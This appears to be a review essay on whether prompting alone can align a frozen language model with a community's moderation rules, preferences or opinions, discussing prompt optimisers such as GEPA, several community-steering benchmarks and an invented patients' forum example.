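# How far prompting can align a frozen language model with a community's own target

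## Frozen models, prompts and a community's target

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers its developers set during training, and on its input, the text someone gives it. Aligning a model means getting it to behave as people want. Developers do most of this during training, aiming for general qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. People with more particular wishes, such as the moderators of an online forum, usually come to the model after training, when they can change only the input.

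For such a group the model is frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed and only its input, the prompt, varies. The community target is the behaviour the group wants from the model. Prompts change what models do, but researchers disagree about how much prompts can achieve and about what a disappointing result proves. A forum that gets poor decisions from a model may need a better prompt, or it may have a model that no prompt can help, and the costs of fixing these two problems differ greatly.

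### Why the weights are out of reach

Most of the strongest models run on their developers' servers, where customers can send and receive text but cannot access the weights. Some providers also sell fine-tuning, further training that changes the weights or adds small trained parts to them, but it is becoming less available. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and in July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027 the remaining customers lose the ability to start new training jobs. Their existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires the base models, which it does routinely. The August 2025 version of GPT-5, for example, shuts down on 11 December 2026. A community that depends on a hosted model can therefore expect to have to use its prompt with a different model before long,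 and any score applies only to the prompt and model that were tested.

Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Even then, many users cannot afford the computing that fine-tuning requires, as Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*. An open model can therefore be frozen for a volunteer-run forum even if a university laboratory could train it.

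### What a prompt can hold

*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, lists the usual components of a prompt: a directive (the instruction or question), examples of the task done correctly, a role or persona for the model to adopt, and additional information such as background facts. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* covers moderation prompts for an open-weight model that OpenAI trained to apply whatever written policy a user supplies. It divides the prompt into an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violations from permitted content, and four to six short examples close to the boundary. OpenAI's early tests suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) work best, although the model can handle about 10,000. The company also advises against words like "generally" and "usually", advice that is hard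 to follow for a community whose rules often use them.

People seem to choose much of what they put in prompts out of habit. In *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts embedded in software, role assignment accounts for over 45% of the techniques found, despite reports that it does little for newer models. The best mix of techniques also varies by model. In *STEER-BENCH*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) tested thirteen models on questions about 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit communities, such as r/Parenting and r/Childfree. For nearly all the models, a dozen sample answers on the same topic, written in line with the community's views, worked better than no context or off-topic samples. Adding the community's name helped the Qwen and Llama models further, while two Claude models did best with the name alone. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the ranking is out of date,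 but a team that tried only one of these formats would have underrated some of them.

A model also receives instructions that the community did not write. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, describe a "prompt stack" in which the provider's rules outrank the application developer's instructions, which in turn outrank the end user's. Of the 287 papers they reviewed on such instructions, some report that stating values in a prompt reduces unsafe output, while several others suggest that models follow built-in values such as helpfulness more reliably than user-defined values. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, conclude that what looks like a hard moderation rule is in practice one more instruction in a hierarchy that the community did not write. For instance, the practices of a forum whose members openly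 compare drug doses could conflict with a provider's rules on medical advice.

### The forms a target takes

Written rules are the easiest target to state, because the community can paste them into the prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that writes its own policy for posts about cheating. The model receives the policy and a post, then returns a verdict with its reasoning. But rules do not settle every decision. Neumann, Turk and colleagues stress that moderators deliberate over edge cases and that the same words mean different things in different communities. A model might therefore apply the written rules carefully and still reach different decisions from the people who wrote them.

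Labelled decisions avoid that problem by taking what the community did as the target. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) collects 4.3 million approvals and removals from the public moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities over five years. It treats the last action on a comment as the correct answer, since that decision stood. About one case in seven was disputed, meaning at least two moderators (some of them bots) acted in opposite directions. Such disputes bear on the agreement limit, which is how well members of a community reproduce their own group's decisions. Votes can also supply labels. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) counts a comment as valued if its score is in the top 5% for its community, and as not valued if it falls below the 70th percentile. That target is the approval of whoever voted, which may not match the rules or the moderators' judgement.

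When the model has to write text rather than classify it, a community can use preference pairs, each consisting of two candidate replies to the same message with the group's preferred one marked. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a program able to predict a community's approval could produce these pairs with little effort by ranking candidate replies, though the program's errors would carry over into the pairs.

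A surveyed population gives a different kind of target, a distribution of answers. If 70% of a group say yes to a question and 30% say no, no single answer is correct, and the model has to reproduce the split.

### Letting the community choose what counts

All of these forms require someone to decide first which qualities matter. In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) call these qualities axes, and they separate choosing the axes from finding out how much of each quality people want. Projects such as PRISM, which collected feedback from 1,500 people of varied backgrounds, deal with positions along the axes. CALMA is a procedure for finding the axes, which researchers and developers usually choose for everyone.

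The method has four stages. Participants first learn about the setting in which the model will work and practise the method on an unrelated topic, so that the practice examples do not influence their ideas. They then talk to the model freely. Next, they review the conversations, label the replies with the values they see in them, and group the labels. Finally, they meet to debate definitions and agree on a list of values.

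The pilot concerned a history tutor for high-school students and involved 11 MIT students, all US citizens, and 15 working professionals from India. The MIT students all labelled the same short passage about Thanksgiving, and their labels ranged from "factual" and "dry" to "racially biased" and "American viewpoint". Both groups often wrote "bias", but the Indian participants mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the MIT students meant race and cultural framing. Simply counting the word would have merged these two concerns. The MIT group ended with six axes and the Indian group with eleven. Both lists included empathy and a suitable level of difficulty. Only the Indian list included avoiding being prescriptive and catching a false premise in a student's question.

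The lists are weak evidence about Americans or Indians. Soni and colleagues did not sample the groups to be representative, and only six MIT students and twelve Indian participants reached the final discussion. The Indian session also lost time to technical trouble, which may explain part of the difference in the lists' length. The pilot does show that two groups can examine the same application and come away with different targets. CALMA produces a set of definitions with sample replies, rather than something a computer can score. Soni and colleagues propose, among other uses, putting both into prompts, which a community with a frozen model could do.

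### Steerability and how to score a match

Steerability is how far someone can move a model's behaviour from its default toward a chosen target. Measuring it requires a score for how well the behaviour matches the target, and the form of the target largely determines which score to use.

For labelled decisions, the simplest score is accuracy, the share of items on which the model's answer matches the label. For preference pairs, it is the share of pairs in which the model picks the same reply as the group. Chen and colleagues report accuracies of around 65% for their best models and 81% for human experts. However, they give a figure of 0.815 in their validation section as Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, so the two percentages may not be on the same scale.

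For a distribution of answers the score is a distance. Total variation distance adds up the differences between the two sets of percentages and halves the result:

TV = ½ Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

Here yᵢ is the share of the group that chose option i and ŷᵢ is the model's share. If 70% of the group say yes and the model's answers split evenly, the distance is 0.2, the fraction of answers that would have to change. Total variation ignores the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a group answers "agree" on a five-point scale. A model that always answers "strongly agree" and one that always answers "strongly disagree" both get the maximum total variation, 1. The Wasserstein distance counts how many steps the answers would have to move, which is one in the first case and three in the second. Dividing by the scale's four steps gives 0.25 and 0.75. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) therefore uses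 the Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and total variation for unordered ones. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) converts the Wasserstein distance into an alignment percentage, where higher is better.

The measured distance between a model's answers and a community's also depends on how researchers extract the model's distribution. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, prompted GPT-4 to match the opinions of various demographic groups. Its average total variation distance was 0.229 when it wrote out the percentages, 0.278 when it wrote a string of 30 simulated answers, and 0.550 when the researchers read off the probabilities it assigned to each answer option. Assuming that every option is equally popular gives 0.363, so GPT-4 was clearly better or clearly worse than an uninformed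 guess depending on the method. Always choosing the group's most common answer gave a distance of about 0.71.

Miehling and colleagues build steerability itself into a number. They place statements of a trait in the prompt as principles ("It's important to do a thorough job in your work") and then ask whether the model would say other statements about the same trait. With W for the Wasserstein distance, their index is:

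γ = [W(default, extreme) − W(steered, extreme)] / W(extreme, opposite extreme)

The "extreme" is the behaviour of a model that gives every answer in the desired direction. An index of zero means that the prompt had no effect, and a negative index means that it moved the model in the wrong direction. A model that already behaves as the group wants has no room to improve and gets an index near zero, so a model can have low steerability and still match the community's target, which is mostly what the community cares about.

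### An invented example: the patients' forum

Suppose a forum for patients wants a model to reproduce its moderators' decisions (the forum and its figures are invented). It has 2,000 past decisions, half of them "keep" and half "remove". The moderators use 1,000 for development, where they may try as many prompts as they like. They hold out the other 1,000 for the final test, because a prompt will look better than it is on the examples used to choose it. With the forum's rules in the prompt, the model matches 71% of the held-out decisions.

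A model that answered "keep" every time would match about half the time, so the prompt has some effect. But the prompted model still gets 290 posts in 1,000 wrong, too many for the moderators to hand the job over to it.

### Four explanations of a low score

The moderators could explain the 71% in four ways. They appear here in order of how much each asserts about the model.

1. Search gap. A better prompt exists and the moderators have not found it. The search gap is the difference between the best prompt found and the best prompt that exists for that model. This explanation asserts no limit in the model at all.
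2. Prompt ceiling. No text would do much better. The prompt ceiling is the best score that any text prompt could get from the frozen model, whatever the reason.
3. Representational ceiling. No text would do much better because the model does not internally make the distinctions that the target needs. If the moderators treat a member's account of her own treatment differently from advice to others, and nothing inside the model separates the two, then on this explanation no wording can draw on the difference.
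4. Lack of capacity. Even training on suitable data would not bring the model to the target. Capacity is what the model could do after such training, as opposed to what it does when prompted.

Prompting can hit a ceiling for reasons other than a model's representations. When Yang and Li (2026) capped a model's output at 150 tokens in *Compile as Hypothesis*, its score fell to 0.15, and none of the six prompting methods they tried raised it. The cut-off text explains the failure without assuming that the model lacked a concept. Even when the ceiling is representational, the model may have the capacity to learn the missing distinction through training.

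A prompt ceiling is the best score that any possible prompt could reach, so it can't be established just by showing that the best prompt somebody tried failed. With a typical vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ strings of 500 tokens, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, there are still far too many sensible ones to test. Leaving sampling error aside, the score for the forum equals the ceiling minus the search gap, which is how far the best prompt found falls short of the best possible one. If the score is 71%, we can't tell from that one measurement whether the ceiling is 72% with a gap of one point or 95% with a gap of 24.

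Yang and Li also ran GPT-6 on a financial-analysis task with prompt optimisers, which propose prompts, score them on examples and keep the better ones. An optimiser called ESPO gained nothing. Another, GEPA, which rewrites the prompt freely after studying its failures, gained 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yang and Li attribute about a quarter of that gain to GEPA having reconstructed the scoring rubric, and the size of the gain is uncertain because their standard test set had only 20 examples. Still, a team that had run only ESPO could reasonably have concluded that prompting had reached its ceiling. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, estimate the search gap from how often repeated searches find the same useful fragments of prompt. They say the estimate covers only what their chosen search methods could eventually find.

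Goyal and colleagues gave three OpenAI models comments from 15 Reddit communities and asked which ones the community valued. The best prompted result was an AUROC of 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, while a small text classifier trained on each community's own comments reached 0.74. They conclude that the relevant patterns "cannot be elicited through prompting alone". That is a strong conclusion to draw from four prompt templates, with and without added context, and no systematic search for better wording. At least one template may have lowered the scores, because it asked whether a comment was in the top 5% by votes when half of the test comments were. A model that took the 5% literally would answer "no" nearly every time. Goyal and colleagues found that the prompted models without further help missed over 80% of the valued comments, and that better prompts substantially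 reduced this bias toward "no".

The trained classifier shows that the comments contain a learnable signal, but it is a different model from the prompted ones. So are the two small language models that Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned, which scored 0.64 and 0.65 without added context. None of these results measures what the prompted models could do after training, or what distinctions they make internally. To measure that, researchers have to work on the same model that failed, using tools such as fine-tuning, soft prompts (short runs of trained numbers placed before the input) and linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states). The patients' forum, with a hosted model and a score of 71%, has none of these tools.

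## The view that a better prompt will reach the target

Some researchers and toolmakers would tell the moderators to keep working on the prompt. They reason that a language model is trained to predict text by an enormous variety of people, including patients and forum moderators, and that to do this well it has to be able to continue text in many different voices. Later training for helpfulness and harmlessness sets the default voice but need not remove the others. On this view, the model can usually already produce the behaviour a community wants, and a low score is mostly the result of a poor prompt.

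Some evidence supports the premise. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) gave 17 models a question from Reddit, several replies, and the share of one community's approval that each reply received, then asked them to pick that community from a list. GPT-4o was right 84% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 were right 82% of the time. The subject of a question must sometimes have given the answer away, but these models clearly hold a lot of information about who approves of what. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compares the internal activity behind values that a model expresses because of its training with the activity behind values that a prompt asks for, and finds that the two partly overlap. A prompt therefore seems to use some of the same machinery as training, but because the overlap is only partial, there may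 be things that only training can reach.

Someone who tries ten prompts by hand has also learned little about what the model can do. DSPy, a software framework that generates and tests prompts automatically, can try more of them, and more systematically. Its *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA* warns that a wording that suits one model can work poorly with another, or stop working when the provider updates the model.

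### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is the optimiser that supporters of this view cite most often. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a program that needs a starting prompt, examples with known answers, a scoring rule, and a language model to do the rewriting. It divides the examples into a feedback set, from which it learns, and a selection set, on which it compares prompts. It then repeats a loop:

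1. Pick a prompt from a pool that at first contains only the starting prompt.
2. Run the frozen model with that prompt on a few feedback examples (three in the paper's experiments), and keep the inputs, the reasoning and the outputs.
3. Score each output and attach a comment in words on what was right or wrong.
4. Give the prompt, the outputs and the comments to the rewriting model, which works out what in the prompt caused the errors and writes a new version.
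5. Run the new version on the same few examples. If the average score has risen, test it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.

When the budget of runs is spent, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

The comments in step 3 carry most of the information. From a bare score, the rewriting model would learn only that the patients' forum kept a post that the frozen model chose to remove. A moderator's note could add that the member was describing her own dose and not advising anyone. Agrawal and colleagues propose using such human explanations where they exist, and DSPy suggests that people who label data write these notes as they go. The standard instruction to the rewriting model is to collect "niche and domain specific" facts about the task and put them in the prompt, because the frozen model may not have them otherwise. GEPA therefore finds better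 ways to ask and also gives the model information it lacked, though the view's slogan about asking well tends to obscure the second part.

In step 1, a program that always revises its best prompt tends to get stuck on small variations of it. GEPA instead records which prompts did best on each example in the selection set. It drops any prompt if another does at least as well on every example and better on some. It then draws at random from the rest, favouring prompts that lead on more examples. A prompt with a mediocre average survives if it is the only one that handles, say, posts about drug interactions, and a later revision can build on it. In a test on four tasks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the best four.

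MIPROv2, the leading optimiser before GEPA, generates a stock of instructions and a stock of worked examples (18 of each in these experiments), then searches for the best combination. A statistical model, updated after each result, predicts which combinations will score well. MIPROv2 learns only from scores, not from comments on why an answer failed. Its prompts consist mostly of examples, and GEPA's were up to 9.2 times shorter.

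### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared both optimisers with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the weights. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. These are the test scores for Qwen3 8B, in per cent:

| Task | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
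| Questions needing several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 55.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Following exact instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Finding evidence for claims (HoVer) | 35.3 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Answering without leaking private data (PUPA) | 80.8 | 81.6 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 20.0 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Mathematics (LiveBench) | 48.7 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
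| Average | 45.2 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks, though its lead on LiveBench was less than a point. It ran the system between 1,839 and 7,051 times per task, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. On AIME, a test of mathematical reasoning, GRPO's training helped more than GEPA's instructions did.

The result is striking, but GRPO is a weak stand-in for what training can do. It added one point on HotpotQA, where a prompt added twenty, and it lost a point on IFBench. Since a page of text produced a gain that the training run missed, the run did not come near the model's capacity. Agrawal and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added parts and leaves the original weights alone, and they tried only a few settings by hand. Training all the weights on a version of HoVer left a similar gap. The experiment still shows that nobody can assume a training run marks the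 upper limit for prompts.

On GPT-4.1 mini, whose weights are closed, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2, and MIPROv2 reached 58.7. Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B reached 62.0 on GPT-4.1 mini without any changes. This is encouraging for a community whose provider retires models every year or so, because the work put into a prompt may carry over to the next model.

None of the six tasks resembles a community's judgement. A program can check whether a document is the right one or a sum is correct, and the comments GEPA receives can be precise. In DSPy's own demonstration, on haiku, GEPA raised the score of GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, from 78.1% to 90.1%, above the 82.4% that the full-sized GPT-5.4 got with the original prompt. The new prompt specifies five, seven and five syllables, no first person, few adjectives and few articles, and the scoring program checks all of these.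 GEPA had recovered the marking scheme, as it partly did in Yang and Li's test on GPT-6. Doing the same for a forum would be useful, because its moderators need its unwritten rules written down, but those rules may be much harder to recover than a syllable count.

GEPA also improves newer models less on some tasks. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran the official GEPA software on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, starting from one-line prompts. On 250 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. Much of DeepSeek's gain came from giving the final answer in the required form, while Qwen solved more problems. On 500 HotpotQA questions neither model improved, and for Qwen GEPA returned the starting prompt because it found nothing better. This does not conflict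 with Agrawal and colleagues' HotpotQA result, because their system had to search for the relevant paragraphs, whereas Giummarra and colleagues supplied them with each question. The later result suggests that a capable model given an easy version of the task may already do what a longer prompt would tell it to do.

The same experiments show why a forum should set aside some decisions for the final test. With DeepSeek on HotpotQA, GEPA's chosen prompt, the best of nine candidates, beat the original by 1.3 points on the 100 selection examples but scored 0.8 points lower on the test questions. In a simulation where no candidate was truly better, picking the best of nine typically gave an apparent gain of 2.6 points.

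### From preference pairs to written instructions

GEPA needs a score for each answer, but a community that wants the model to write in a certain way may have only preference pairs. *Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) turns such pairs into a prompt. One language model reads 20 pairs and proposes rules that would explain the choices. The program groups similar rules, removes duplicates, tests the rest on held-out pairs, and ranks them by how often they apply and how accurate they are. A second model turns the best ones into a specification of 150 to 300 words, which goes in front of every request.

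Krishnan and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen 2.5 32B: the plain model, the model with the specification, and the model after direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO fine-tunes a model to make the preferred reply in each pair more likely than the rejected one. Here it used 1,000 training pairs, or 900 for one small dataset. The seven datasets covered mathematics, code, technical questions, therapy replies and general helpfulness. Another language model, GLM-5.1, judged which of two replies was better on about 100 new requests per dataset.

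The specification beat DPO on all seven datasets, with an average win rate of 75%, ranging from 83% on technical questions to 58% on general helpfulness. In an earlier comparison on five of the datasets, specifications written as a flowing description of an expert beat DPO 70% of the time, while specifications that listed the same rules by number won 47%. On the therapy replies, the win rates were 60% and 11%. This is about the best evidence in the paper for the view that most failures come from poor prompts, since only the presentation of the rules changed. Neither choosing the 20 pairs carefully nor adding more pairs helped.

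The specification's 75% win rate over DPO needs some discounting. It is hard to explain because the two did about equally well against the plain model, with the specification winning 70% of comparisons and DPO 71%. No people rated the replies, and Krishnan and colleagues report that the judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in 13% to 25% of cases. In small checks on pairs with a known preference, the judge matched that preference 60% to 75% of the time. It gave no usable verdict on about 70% of the therapy pairs, which is a concern for a community such as a patients' forum.

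The method failed on general helpfulness. Replies written with the specification beat the plain model's replies only 55% of the time, which could be chance, while DPO's beat them 70% of the time. When a different model, Gemma, was the judge, the specification won only 29% of comparisons with DPO on this dataset. Krishnan and colleagues attribute the failure to the data, because the requests range over everything people ask and no short set of rules covers the preferences, whereas DPO can learn them without stating them as rules. The method suits a community with a narrow purpose and settled habits better than one whose members disagree about several things at once. Any bias in the 20 pairs also goes into the specification, although members can at least read it there and change it.

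### Testing whether a prompt steers toward a value

A community may also want to know if a prompt moves the model's replies toward something it cares about, such as respect for tradition, before anyone has collected preferences. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, offer a four-step procedure. A classifier marks which values are present in each text of a test set. The model then replies to each text under a prompt that asks for one particular value, and the classifier marks the values in the result. Finally, a formula compares before and after. For each value v:

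S(v) = gains + retained − losses − ½ neutrals

In gains, the value appeared only after the prompt; in retained cases, both before and after; in losses, only before; and in neutrals, at neither point. S is then rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 the best.

They tested it on 1,000 short dialogues with the ten values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including benevolence, security and conformity. The baseline prompt asked for "a short response", and the candidate prompt asked for one that aligned with a named value. For self-direction, the baseline produced 175 gains, 192 retained, 118 losses and 515 neutrals, so S was −8.5, or 0.39 after rescaling. Naming the value produced 550 gains, 292 retained, 18 losses and 140 neutrals, which raised S to 754, or 0.85 after rescaling. Across all ten values, the rescaled score rose from 0.57 to 0.83. Conformity rose least,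 from 0.44 to 0.54.

So one added phrase moved a 13-billion-parameter model a long way without an optimiser, but the measurement is rough. The classifier scored an F1 of 0.66 (a combined measure of missed and false detections, where 1 is perfect) on its own test data. Its input included the last turn of the dialogue as well as the reply, so a value expressed by the previous speaker could be counted as the model's. A reply can also express a value in a way that members of the community would find clumsy or wrong. A forum could use the same procedure with its own list of values if it had a classifier that could recognise them.

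### Steer-Bench

Steer-Bench, a benchmark of Reddit communities by Chen and colleagues, is a harder test of this view because it measures whether a prompted model answers as a particular community would. Its 30 pairs of communities cover 19 subjects, and the communities in each pair discuss the same things from opposing positions, such as r/atheism and r/Christianity, r/keto and r/vegan, or r/apple and r/Android.

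Chen and colleagues collected posts and comments from 2024 and used a topic-modelling program to find 347 topics that both communities in a pair discussed. For each topic, they gave GPT-4o 50 comments from each community, replacing the communities' names with "r/A" and "r/B" so that it would rely on the comments. GPT-4o wrote open questions with a typical answer from each community, and these answers became the sample answers in prompts. It also wrote multiple-choice questions with four options and marked the option each community would choose. This produced 5,552 test items. Chen and colleagues call the answers to these items silver labels because a model, rather than a person, supplied them.

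Four volunteers familiar with Reddit checked a sample, skipping communities they did not know. They matched answers to communities and answered multiple-choice questions. Their agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was 0.712 on Fleiss' kappa. Their combined answers agreed with GPT-4o's at 0.815 on Cohen's kappa, the equivalent measure for two sets of answers.

The benchmark then scored 13 models with five kinds of prompt. Accuracy in per cent for six of them:

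| Model | No context | Off-topic samples | Community's name | On-topic samples | On-topic samples and name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.9 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53.2 | 57.3 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.5 | 58.5 | 60.9 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.3 | 53.6 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 59.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 52.9 | 32.3 | 56.3 | 51.1 | 51.6 |
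| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.6 | 26.1 | 31.4 | 30.6 | 31.1 |

Without context, a model cannot tell which community it is answering for, so on any question where the two sides differ it can be right for only one of them. The scores of 53% to 55% in the first column are therefore about as high as a model could get without that context, unless the two sides often gave the same answer. The better models gained roughly ten points from context that identifies the community. For the Claude models, the name alone worked best, which is consistent with their already having information about these communities.

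DeepSeek-V3's scores are barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues suspect that its mostly non-English training data left it poorly matched to English-speaking communities. That is hard to reconcile with its results on CommunityBench, where a version of DeepSeek-V3 had the best score of all 17 models at picking a community's preferred reply. A fault in how the model returned its answers, or in how the test processed them, seems at least as likely an explanation.

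Larger models usually did better than smaller ones in the same family. Diet and religion were easy, with the best models scoring above 70%, while music was hard. Some subjects had very few items (32 for abortion, 48 for music), so differences of a few points in their scores mean little.

The best models score about 65%, and the volunteer experts 81%. If the 81% is actually the kappa of 0.815, the experts' raw agreement would be higher, around 91% when two options are equally common, and the gap would be wider than reported. However, the experts had an easier task because they chose between two options, while the models chose among four. There is a gap, but we can't determine its size from these numbers.

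### What the gap does to the view, and the replies to it

A dozen well-chosen sample answers plus the community's name reached only 65%, which is lower than we should expect if models already contained every community's perspective and only needed asking. Scores were lower still on CommunityBench, which covers 6,919 communities. When Lin and Wei gave models a profile of a community and asked which of about four replies its members preferred, the best score was 40%. Models did worse on small communities than on popular ones, which is a concern for a patients' forum. GPT-4o could name the community 84% of the time but picked its preferred reply only 39% of the time, so having information about a group evidently doesn't ensure that a model can predict the group's choices.

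The strongest reply from people who hold this view is that neither benchmark used an optimiser to search for better prompts. Steer-Bench compared five fixed formats and CommunityBench used one consistent format, so both measure what ordinary prompts achieve. Even running the optimiser GEPA would not have settled the matter, because the best prompt it finds is often not the best available. In seven of the ten combinations of model and dataset in *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026), the best result came from one of the GEPA variants that test more revisions in parallel and validate less often.

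Supporters of this view can also say that the prompts lacked information. In CommunityBench, every model improved as the description of the community grew from basic facts to a summary to the raw conversations. Steer-Bench supports this argument less. With 12, 24 and 36 sample answers, Llama-3.3-70B scored 64.3%, 64.3% and 64.5%, and Qwen2.5-32B stayed between 63.9% and 64.0%. Examples beyond the first 12 barely helped, so any further gain would have to come from a different kind of content, such as explicit rules.

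A third reply is that fine-tuning did not close the gap either. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned five of the smaller models on the sample answers, and most did worse than they had with prompts. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 60.7% to 56.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 55.5% to 50.9%. Only the smallest Llama clearly improved. But each community had only 200 to 500 training pairs, so the results are weak evidence of what the models could learn.

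Finally, the newest model in either benchmark, Grok-4, came out in July 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. But skill at reasoning does not obviously carry over to this kind of task. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step before answering, scored 32% on community preferences, compared with 40% for the plainer DeepSeek-V3.

The weakness of the first reply is that any failed prompt can be blamed on the search. The view is therefore testable only if its holders name a result that would change their minds. That result could be a search that has measurably stopped finding better prompts, or a much higher score from training the same model on the same examples. Mathematical proofs about what prompts can express are also relevant, as is the poor record of personas on opinion surveys, which the view's critics often cite.

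The invented patients' forum now runs GEPA on its 1,000 development decisions, using the moderators' reasons for removing posts as feedback. The new prompt matches 77% of the 1,000 held-out decisions, up from 71%. This net gain of 60 correct decisions cuts the original 290 errors by about a fifth, leaving 230. The moderators can also read the rules that GEPA wrote and correct any they dislike. A believer in prompting would note that this is one run of one optimiser and try others. She would also ask how often the moderators agree with each other, since we can't expect a prompt to match decisions that the moderators would not repeat themselves.

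## The view that the model's existing concepts limit what a prompt can do

A sceptic could look at the 230 errors that remain in the invented forum and advise the moderators to stop rewriting the prompt. By the time a community uses a model, the model has already been trained on millions of documents that discuss and define words like "toxic" and "fair", and then on human ratings of good and bad replies. It therefore has a working concept of each word, which competes with any definition in the prompt. The model does well when the community uses the word in roughly the usual way, because the prompt and the training agree. When the community's meaning differs, the model's answers tend to revert to the usual one, especially on posts that the written rules do not plainly settle.

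Human moderators have a similar difficulty. Two people can apply the same rulebook differently because they started with different ideas of what is rude, and better wording may not bring them to agree.

If this view is right, some errors should persist through most changes of prompt, a model's most confident errors should be the most likely to persist, and the models whose own concept is closest to the community's should score highest. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) tests for all three patterns.

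### Nine models and five meanings of "toxic"

They used five datasets of messages with labels such as toxic, hateful or offensive: two from social media, one from gaming chat, one from comments on Fox News articles and one from an online forum. The datasets define their targets differently. The Fox News labels cover only comments that threaten or demean people over an identity such as gender or ethnicity, while the forum labels cover any rude or unreasonable comment likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Casanova and colleagues drew 1,000 messages per dataset for each of nine models, asked for a label and a confidence from 0 to 100, and repeated this with different prompts. Accuracy in per cent, averaged over the datasets:

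| Prompt | All nine models | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the concept only | 80.3 | 80.5 | 81.3 | 81.6 |
| The dataset's own definition | 82.0 | 82.3 | 83.0 | 83.3 |
| Four random examples | 81.5 | 82.0 | 82.6 | 84.1 |
| Definition and four examples | 81.6 | 83.0 | 83.8 | 83.3 |
| Examples chosen by DSPy | 80.2 | 77.5 | 80.9 | 84.4 |
| Examples chosen by DSPy, and definition | 81.5 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 84.3 |
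| A definition from another dataset | 80.3 | 79.0 | 80.7 | 81.1 |

The correct definition added only 1.7 points on average, and no other prompt did better. Casanova and colleagues overstate the DSPy results when they take them as confirmation that the ceiling "reflects model-internalized priors rather than suboptimal prompt design". GEPA made its gains by rewriting the instructions, but in this experiment DSPy only picked examples from a pool of 100 labelled messages.

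They then measured how often another prompt corrected a model on messages it had got wrong with the bare prompt. This rescue rate was 34.8% overall. It ranged from 27.8% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 44.2% for the much smaller Mistral Small 24B, so larger models were not easier to correct. A model's confidence mattered more than its size. The rate peaked at 51.8% for errors made with 60% to 70% confidence and fell to 20.8% for errors made with more than 90% confidence.

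Correcting the models over several turns did not fix most errors either. For six of the models, Casanova and colleagues took 100 errors per dataset and gave the model examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider. After three turns, the models had corrected 18.7% of the errors and 8.5% of the most confident ones. Single prompts did better. This may be because the models could see their earlier answers in the multi-turn exchanges and tended to repeat them.

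### What the rescue rate can and cannot show

Casanova and colleagues describe nearly two-thirds of the errors as resistant to any prompting strategy, but the 34.8% rescue rate does not establish this, because it is an average over prompts, five of which used a definition from another dataset. If three prompts each correct a different one of three errors, the average rescue rate is 33%, even though every error has a prompt that corrects it.

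The borrowed definitions do not seem to have lowered the average, though. With the correct definition, the models changed 11.3% of their labels and gained 1.7 points of accuracy. There are only two labels, so every change either corrects an error or creates one. Corrections must have made up about 6.5 points of the 11.3 and new errors about 4.8, which gives a rescue rate of about 33% for the correct definition alone.

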